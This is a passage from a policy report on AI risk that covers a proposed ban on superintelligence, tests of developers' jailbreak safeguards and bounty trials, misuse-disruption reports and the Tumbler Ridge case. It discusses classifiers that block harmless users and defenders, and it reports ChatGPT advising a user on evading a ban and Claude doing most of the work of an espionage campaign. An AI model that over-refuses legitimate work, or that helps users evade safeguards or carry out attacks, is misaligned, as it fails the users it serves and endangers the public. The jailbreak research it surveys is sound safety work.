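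Winning a freeze is much harder. California's legislature has passed a frontier AI law that requires disclosure rather than banning models, and a judge might hesitate to impose a stricter policy. The order would also need a measure of capability, since a new model may be better at biology and worse at programming. Even if the plaintiffs won, the order would cover only five companies. When someone in Hawaii sued earlier to keep ChatGPT out of the state, OpenAI answered that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, as the plaintiff recounted in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

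Courts may find narrower requests easier to grant. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

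New legislation would give a ban a firmer legal basis than these suits or the export controls the US government used against Fable 5 in June. But the American bill would need the signature of a president who opposes it or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress. The British bill has no government support, and bills from individual members rarely become law.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

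Trump rejects a slowdown because he believes it would let China catch up. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. In a speech to the United Nations, he promised to "only encourage superintelligence". However, Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* points out that he seemed not to know the word's technical meaning and was mostly proposing a new name for AI.

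China dismissed the American companies' calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". But it was responding to an essay in which Amodei had called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world, so its answer is weak evidence of how it would respond to a proposal to bind both countries equally.

Campaigners reply that neither country would gain from superintelligence, because neither could control it. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and make agreements to prevent it abroad. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told the Brazilian magazine Exame that a deal between the two countries would be enough to stop everyone else, and that treaties tend to come quickly in a crisis (*'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'*, 2026). According to Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium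 on superintelligence research*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined.

This reply is persuasive only if both governments expect to lose control of the technology. The risk of misuse gives them different incentives from the risk of losing control, because a model that can break into foreign networks is valuable to the intelligence service that controls it. The two countries could still agree to keep such models away from criminals and terrorists. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in a similar way to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, while keeping thousands of their own.

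If only one country stopped developing frontier models, it would gain little. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Money and the needs of defenders

A ban would also destroy a lot of wealth. The companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars, which investors expect to earn back from future models. Owners and employees would lose a great deal and so have strong reason to lobby against a ban, while each member of the public would gain only a small reduction in risk.

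Under MIRI's treaty, the companies could keep selling access to their existing models, so they would lose their expected growth but not all of their income. Some investors might welcome an end to the spending race. Breakthrough Journal mentions a suspicion that company leaders support a slowdown in order to spend less. Still, a company that expects to win the race has little reason to give it up, and the largest ones have the money to keep trying.

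A better argument against a ban is that defenders need these models. According to Persuasion, the head of the US National Security Agency said that Claude Mythos Preview broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Network owners would want to find such weaknesses before an enemy did. If one country stopped developing these models, its banks and hospitals would eventually have to defend themselves with older tools than their attackers had.

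Under a worldwide halt, though, attackers would also be limited to old models. Heath Mullins of the security firm ExtraHop expects every organisation to depend on AI agents for its defence, but he also told TechRadar that a slower pace would give the security industry time to catch up. Scher and colleagues accept that defenders may eventually secure all important software, but they worry about the period before then, and about weapons, such as biological ones, for which defence costs far more than attack. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can distribute a new vaccine that quickly. The defenders' argument is therefore much stronger for cyberattacks than for pandemics.

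### Defining and checking what is banned

A law against superintelligence has to define something that does not exist. The Sanders–Casar bill covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. But according to a summary quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, it also covers systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet that description.

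Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by its effects, as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can make human authorities ineffective, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This definition avoids comparisons with human intelligence, but it may also cover ordinary hacking tools. In November 2026 an attack that Burnham said was "enabled using AI tools" forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. A court would have to decide whether a model that helps a criminal do this is superintelligent. Developers would also struggle to know beforehand whether the ban covered a planned model.

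Limits on computation are easier to define, and compliance can partly be checked. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, large buildings and a great deal of electricity. Belfield found that only one to three companies carried out many of the steps in the AI supply chain, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control had 6 to 59 manufacturers. In this respect, AI chips may be easier to track than nuclear equipment.

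However, the same chips train new models and run existing ones, so inspectors would have to find out what a data centre was computing, whereas they can treat highly enriched uranium in an undeclared building as evidence of a violation. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, which intelligence agencies and companies would both resist.

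Better training methods would also weaken any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After t years, a model as good as GPT-4 would therefore need:

(2 × 10^25) / 3^t operations

The requirement falls below the treaty's limit of 10^24 after about 2.7 years. After ten years it would be almost 60,000 times smaller than at the start, and inspectors would have to look for ordinary computers. The treaty therefore restricts research. This is its least attractive feature, because a government would have to monitor researchers to enforce it, which it does not have to do to count chips.

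### Why worried company leaders prefer pacing

The leaders of several AI companies say the technology could cause a catastrophe, but few want a ban. Amodei supports "pacing", which means slowing progress enough for safety work and outside checks to keep up while training continues. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak to reveal much about later dangers. Now he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, since researchers have much better models to study.

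Pacing also suits the companies. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. He may be right, but because his company would benefit from pacing, his preference for it is not independent evidence that a ban would be worse.

Miotti argues that slowing the development of superintelligence does nothing to prevent extinction. If researchers could never make superintelligence controllable, extra time would only postpone the disaster. The case for slowing down is stronger for misuse, because that danger depends heavily on the gap between what attackers can do and what safeguards and defences can stop. A delay gives defenders a chance to narrow the gap, but it helps only if they use the time well and other developers do not use it to catch up and release similar models without safeguards.

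Even governments that are worried about AI tend to agree with the company leaders. Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on human control of AI in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his four proposed safeguards, which do not include a ban on superintelligence.

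### Public worry and the odds of a ban

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll the month before found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Team Human cites another September poll, by the progressive group Data for Progress, in which 68% supported a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

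Neither of the first two polls included a question about a ban. Someone who thinks that AI is moving too fast may want pacing, better tests or help for workers. The people who signed Team Human's pledge have varied concerns. One creator is worried about misinformation and another about the environment and critical thinking, and a ban on superintelligence would do little about any of these. Poll respondents also give up nothing by agreeing to a proposal, and they might answer differently if the question mentioned a Chinese lead or the value of their pensions.

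A ban would also need a government willing to act on the majority's worries. Trump can veto a bill, and he has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Published judgements of the odds of a ban are mostly informal. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill long odds in the then Republican-controlled Congress. The Democratic victory in November removed one obstacle, but many Democrats prefer milder rules. In Britain, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* considered Sobel's bill unlikely to progress much further. Neither article gives a numerical probability, and both assess particular bills under present governments, so they are much weaker evidence of what lawmakers would do after a disaster.

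### Technologies that countries have banned or halted

Campaigners point out that countries have restricted dangerous things before. Team Human cites nuclear weapons, smallpox and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Smallpox is the least useful comparison, because hardly anyone wanted to keep it. Biological weapons and early genetic engineering are closer comparisons to frontier AI.

| Case | What happened | What helped | How frontier AI differs |
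|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-damaging chemicals, from 1987 | Countries phased them out | A few producers, workable substitutes and trade limits on countries that stayed out | It also has few producers, but no obvious substitute |
| Nuclear weapons, from 1968 | A treaty let five states keep them and barred other members from acquiring them | Scarce materials that inspectors can measure | Its chips are scarce but have many ordinary uses |
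| Biological weapons, from 1972 | A treaty banned the whole class | Armies saw limited use for them | Armies and businesses both want it |
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Scientists paused some experiments, then resumed under containment rules | A small field with little money at stake | The companies have invested enormous sums |

The ozone treaty came closest to complete success. Governments knew exactly which chemicals they were banning, and industry could sell substitutes. A ban on superintelligence would have neither advantage. The companies expect superintelligence to be worth far more than ordinary AI, which Miotti would say is the substitute.

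The ban on biological weapons shows the risk of banning something without verifying compliance. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years after signing it. A secret AI project would probably be harder to hide than a biological laboratory as long as it needed a huge data centre, but if better methods removed that need, it would probably be easier to hide.

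The pause in gene splicing resembles pacing more than a ban. The scientists stopped certain experiments for months, agreed on precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, and went back to work. They did this without a treaty because there were few of them and they were not yet competing for a large market. An AI treaty modeled on the nuclear one could let the leading countries keep the technology and stop it from spreading. The countries left out would resent this, as many countries without nuclear weapons have, and the leading countries could still misuse the models themselves.

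### Unlikely and undesirable

Scher and colleagues want a ban but think it unlikely, and they wrote their treaty so that governments would have a text ready if the politics changed. Some of the obstacles are not permanent. A president's term ends, and a catastrophe could make both the US and Chinese governments more willing to negotiate. The technical obstacle may get worse in the meantime, because chips spread and training methods improve.

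Others think a ban would be wrong even if it were possible. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a halt lasting decades would lead to many preventable deaths. A government could also use the surveillance of chips and researchers to control its critics. Breakthrough Journal questions the need for sweeping measures, since new risks usually resemble old ones and narrower remedies are available. It argues that the fear of extinction has distracted from the more obvious danger of people misusing AI.

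Whether a ban is worth its drawbacks depends largely on which harm it is meant to prevent. If superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone, even very large drawbacks might be acceptable. They clearly would not be acceptable for preventing theft and extortion, because better security and policing can reduce those crimes without stopping medical research. Biological weapons are the hardest case. The possible harm is enormous, but a ban on releasing a particular model, or controls on the materials an attacker needs, might prevent much of it with far smaller drawbacks.

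Some of the tools needed to enforce a general ban would be useful even without one. A government that knew where large clusters of chips were could check whether a developer had obeyed an order to stop training one dangerous model. It could also notice if a criminal group or a foreign state were building a comparable model.

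## Do developers' safeguards stop misuse?

Campaigners for a ban argue that people can break any safeguard. Companies that want to be the first line of defence rely on safeguards when they release powerful models to the public. Researchers have tested these safeguards by attacking them, and developers publish reports on the criminals they have caught.

### How long a jailbreak takes

Experts at Britain's AISI pose as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, which bypasses a model's safeguards for a whole class of harmful tasks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), they found one for every system they had tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

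Some safeguards have become much harder to break. AISI tested the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart, against requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known technique. Breaking the second system's took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique. AISI expects a novice to need far longer, but a determined group could easily have an expert spend a day on it.

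Safeguards are weaker against other kinds of misuse than against biological misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the time needed to jailbreak a model at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Biology is easier to guard because fewer people have innocent reasons to ask the most dangerous questions. Safeguards against hacking have improved since then. The Decoder reports that in spring 2026 AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

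A more capable model is not necessarily better protected. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance. The developer's effort mattered more. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak below $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs for the most and least resistant models differed more than a hundredfold.

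Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, was more pessimistic about Fable 5. Franco's automated campaign attacked that model and Claude Opus 4.8 hundreds of thousands of times, using 7,826 harmful aims, and a panel of three AI judges checked each apparent success. Franco concluded that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". This is compatible with FAR.AI's result, because FAR.AI looked for techniques that worked reliably on weapons and hacking tasks, while Franco's campaign covered ten categories of harm, some of which Anthropic may guard less closely.

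Anthropic has also paid people to attack its safety classifiers. In a trial it described in early 2025, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get a prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions. None won the full $15,000 reward, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then let the public attack a more permissive version for a week. Four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and the company paid out $55,000. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had found one serious weakness in a newer version during another 1,700 hours of attacks. A month later AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

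A developer sets the rules of its own trials, so outside tests are more convincing. Anthropic acknowledges that US and UK government testers found a range of weaknesses in its classifiers, some of them after it had put the classifiers into use. OpenAI says that its newer model, Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a better than even chance of getting at least one answer:

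1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

The calculation shows why a developer needs to detect failed attempts as well as block them, although real attempts are not independent and other safeguards may stop an answer when the model does not refuse.

Outsiders often cannot tell how serious a reported jailbreak is. Shortly after Fable 5's release in June 2026, Anthropic disputed a claim that someone had jailbroken it, according to SecurityWeek, and a separate report from Amazon led the US government to intervene. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. If a researcher doesn't report a jailbreak for fear of being sued or losing their account, criminals who also find it can still use it.

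### The price of a stricter filter

Developers can make their classifiers stricter, but malicious requests are so rare that even a very accurate classifier mostly blocks innocent people. In an invented example, a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones:

100 × 99% = 99 malicious requests caught, and 1 missed

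9,999,900 × 1% ≈ 100,000 harmless requests blocked

The classifier blocks about 1,000 harmless requests for every malicious one. If a company banned every user whose request it blocked, nearly all the banned users would therefore be innocent customers.

Fewer false alarms would help a lot. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its newer classifiers refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, the example would produce about 5,000 false alarms, or 50 for each malicious request caught. A developer can also send blocked requests to a second classifier. If both classifiers had the example's original error rates and made mistakes independently, 98 malicious requests and about 1,000 harmless ones would remain blocked. In practice the gain would be smaller, because classifiers often wrongly block the same harmless requests.

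The false alarms also fall mostly on people whose work resembles an attacker's. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a network to test it, writing exploits | Block everything until it can limit access to people it trusts |
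| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Security professionals routinely do much of the high-risk work, but they cannot use Fable 5 for it. Even some prohibited activities, such as getting past security software, are a regular part of defensive work. Anthropic prohibits them because they help attackers far more than they help defenders.

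Anthropic tries to decide what to block by considering what a model adds to existing tools. It wants to stop Fable 5 from finding a flaw only if other widely available models cannot find it, so what it blocks changes as those models improve. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021. Today it would score zero on Anthropic's draft scale, because every security scanner detects that flaw.

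A classifier that blocks defenders can do more harm than it prevents. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the 100,000 harmless requests blocked in the example would have led a defender to fix a flaw before an attacker used it. The classifier would then have prevented 100 of these fixes while stopping 99 malicious requests. The real loss is probably smaller, since a defender can try another model. But attackers can do that too, and they may be willing to use models that defenders would not.

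### What the companies caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most notable cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, a good deal of misuse had already happened before it intervened.

| Case | What the users had already done |
|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority |
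| Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Stole more than a terabyte from one company and the data of about 200 customers of another |
| French-speaking activist working alone | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets and published a database for looking up members of a political movement |
| Weapons builders in Yemen | Test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |
| Dating-app studio in China | Ran 4,700 fake personas that talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
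| French advertising agency | Published 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, with little sign of a real audience |

Anthropic's safeguards hindered some of these users. They blocked many, but not all, of the rocket builders' requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian spyware developer, but was less consistent when the purpose was less obvious. The dating-app studio met almost no resistance, because a conversation with a lonely stranger looks like ordinary role-play unless one knows that the stranger thinks they are talking to a real person.

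The time available to stop misuse depends heavily on its type. A propaganda network has to write its articles before it can publish them, so Anthropic can sometimes close the account before the campaign reaches an audience. A break-in may leave only a few hours to respond. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

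A ban may not last long either. In May 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. Its classifier had already blocked the request that drew the company's attention, a grant proposal to make a virus more dangerous. The operator regained access within days. The platform's developer also set it up to send requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Such rerouting greatly reduces the benefit of one company's strict safeguards when other frontier models are a hundred times cheaper to jailbreak.

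Safeguards can still limit the quality of help a user gets. A researcher who spent weeks planning work on bird flu had to use two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones block such research. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. In another case, the more capable Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on pox viruses in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the application proposed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It concludes that classifiers alone cannot separate good from bad uses of such research, and that it should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

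Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November. According to Anthropic, the AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in mainly for important decisions. By September 2026, Anthropic was seeing the same way of working among every type of attacker it investigated, including criminals and lone activists. Exposing the first campaign had evidently not stopped others from adopting its methods, and by then anyone could download software that automated much of the work.

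OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish similar reports. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that attackers were mostly using its models to speed up familiar methods. A month later Google described malware that queried a language model while running. In July 2026 Microsoft reported attacks through hotel Wi-Fi that used the same method as the Russian group that Anthropic described. Microsoft can see what happens on victims' computers and Anthropic can see what attackers ask Claude to do, so together they can trace an attack that neither could trace alone.

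### The misuse nobody noticed

All of these reports leave out users who were never caught. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to build tools for attacks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Users who avoided detection may behave quite differently.

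Anthropic's own systems miss some misuse. The company learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from outside investigators, and by then the operation was broadcasting daily through a local radio station.

Anthropic also reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models, and points out that they have stronger safeguards. This is encouraging, but the safeguards may not be the reason. Fable 5 reached the public only in June 2026, so criminals had less time to use it. Cheaper models may also have been good enough for them, or they may have used Fable without Anthropic noticing.

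Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution could help here. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many of a second catch carry the mark. Suppose that a developer's own systems find 100 malicious accounts. Outside investigators independently find 20, of which 10 are already on the developer's list. The estimated total is:

100 × 20 / 10 = 200 malicious accounts

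The developer would therefore have missed about half of them. If both methods mainly catch careless criminals, they will overlap more and the true total will be higher than the estimate. Developers could still learn from this calculation if they recorded which cases outsiders found independently.

### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

A developer may notice a dangerous user and still not prevent the harm. On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then committed suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company had considered telling the police but told them only after the attack.

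About a dozen employees had debated what to do. Some thought the conversations pointed to real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to warn the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*. The leaders decided against it. OpenAI said it reported users only when there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that this account had not appeared to meet that test. It also said that reporting too many people raises privacy concerns and that unannounced police visits can be distressing.

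The ban also failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT, because the attacker had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the attacker's name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, and to strengthen its procedures for calling the police when conversations cross into "an imminent and credible risk". The first account had not met a similar test, so the effect of this last promise depends on how staff interpret those words.

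Psychotherapists face a similar dilemma. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that therapists who know, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. But a therapist has met the patient and can ask further questions. OpenAI's staff had only text to judge from, and many people write about violence because they are angry or working on a novel.

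Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the accounts a company bans for violent content belongs to a future attacker. If the company reported them all, the police would look into 999 harmless people for each attacker they had a chance to stop. This might be acceptable if officers only checked each name against gun records and earlier complaints, but much less so if they visited each person at home. A company could therefore report more cases if it and the police agreed on a mild first response. This approach would have suited the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI's staff had already investigated the attacker's account and considered it dangerous enough to close.

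Nobody can know whether a warning would have prevented the attack. The police might have found no grounds to act, but they could have compared OpenAI's information with other signs, such as the attacker's posts elsewhere about psychotic breaks and mass shooters.

OpenAI faces several lawsuits over its role in the Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which eight people died. In September 2026 Mother Jones published parts of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, which had reportedly given advice on avoiding another ban (MobileSyrup, *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter*, 2026). Canada's federal government said the report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, 2026). British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company asked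 a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The dispute shows how hard it can be for a regulator to examine a developer's decisions afterwards, even in a case this serious.

### What the safeguards hold back

A safeguard matters only if the model would otherwise give an attacker help that is hard to get elsewhere. For biological weapons, the best evidence is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks similar to the steps for producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, which was four or five people in each group. The trial found no significant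 difference between them.

The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, but chance could explain this. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills that novices lack.

AISI found a much larger effect on planning. Non-experts with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with a group that used only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. AISI also found that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. However, people who are doing well may also ask more questions, so this does not prove that consulting the model caused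 their success.

A good plan is apparently not enough for most beginners, who still have to keep cells alive and avoid contamination. But the trial tested models from mid-2025. Anthropic says its own 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biology, and that it can no longer say this of today's models. Developers have therefore built their strongest safeguards against a danger that experiments have only partly confirmed. That is reasonable when the harm could be a pandemic, but it leaves weaker protection against the theft and extortion that criminals already commit with AI.

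The evidence of what an unrestricted model can do is much clearer for hacking. In December 2026 AISI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards off. The models had to take control of part of a simulated company network with strong protection and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

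The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was watching, and AISI had turned off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems they should have had to break into first. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI thought a bigger budget or a human helper could have improved the models' results.

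These tests suggest that safeguards are holding back a substantial ability. AISI expects the safeguards to give defenders more time but not to last forever, because the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly and not every developer will protect its models well.

The price of a jailbreak gives a rough measure of how much safeguards add to an attacker's costs. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than $14,000. If one for GPT-6.2 Astra cost $14,000, it would cost about 83 times as much as a typical successful run in AISI's test. This might deter someone who wanted to attack a single small company. But an attacker can reuse a jailbreak, and over 1,000 attacks it would add only $14 to each. If the developer fixed it after ten attacks, it would add $1,400 to each.

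## Do companies keep their safeguards under commercial pressure?

Safeguards take computing power to run, block some paying customers and can delay a launch. The case for relying on developers therefore depends on whether they will keep protecting the public even when a competitor spends less on safeguards.

### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies are about to finish equally capable models. Each can either spend two more months strengthening its safeguards or release its model immediately with weaker ones. The table shows invented figures for their profits, in billions of dollars.

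| | B waits | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 12 |
| A releases at once | A earns 12, B earns 4 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

Company A earns more by releasing at once, whether B waits (12 instead of 10) or not (8 instead of 4). B faces the same choice, so both release at once and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the losses of people whom criminals rob with the help of the weaker models.

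Now suppose that weak safeguards cost a company 3 in lost customers, resignations and lawsuits. If B waits, A earns 12 − 3 = 9 by releasing at once, which is less than the 10 it earns by waiting. If B releases at once, A earns 8 − 3 = 5 by doing the same, which is more than the 4 it earns by waiting. Each company does best by copying what it expects the other to do. A cost above 4 would make waiting the better choice in either case, and with a cost below 2 both companies would still release at once.

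Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a similar problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Unlike the companies in the table, real developers release models several times a year, so each can respond to what the others did last time. This discourages a company from weakening its safeguards, but only if its competitors would notice. They can see when it releases a model but can't easily judge how strong its filters are.

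### Pressure to be careful

Staff may have the most direct influence on safeguards, because companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

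Amodei has an obvious interest in this story, but events in 2026 give it some support. In July more than 1,100 employees of four leading companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, and by early September both had revealed that they had paused some of their training. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. Both companies had also just had embarrassing failures, so the letter was probably not the only cause.

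A reputation for safety may attract customers, but it is a weak incentive to prevent misuse. A bank gains little protection by buying from a developer with strong safeguards, because criminals can attack it with another company's model. But the bank notices immediately when a filter blocks its own programmers.

Insurers could reward careful developers with lower premiums, as they do for buildings with sprinklers. But they would need to estimate how often safeguards fail and how much harm follows, and there is little historical data on the worst cases.

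Fear of regulation also gives companies a reason to behave well, since a scandal can lead to strict laws for the whole industry. But the company that causes the scandal bears only part of the burden of those laws, and its competitors bear the rest.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, to share information about attempts to get around safeguards, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other commitments covered labels for AI-made content, public reporting, research on risks to society and the use of AI for problems such as climate change.

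*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on these promises, using 30 yes-or-no indicators and evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. For protecting trained parameters, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

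A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, so it does not prove that the company broke it. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and some signatories do little model development of their own. A high score is also weak evidence that the commitments worked, because companies got credit for things they might have done anyway. None of the study's indicators measures how well a model's safeguards against misuse work, or whether a company weakened them after release.

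Companies made stricter commitments around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the 20 eventual signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

Eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had published no framework by late 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, found that nine of the 12 published frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Fewer than half of the signatories had therefore written down the most demanding part of their commitments.

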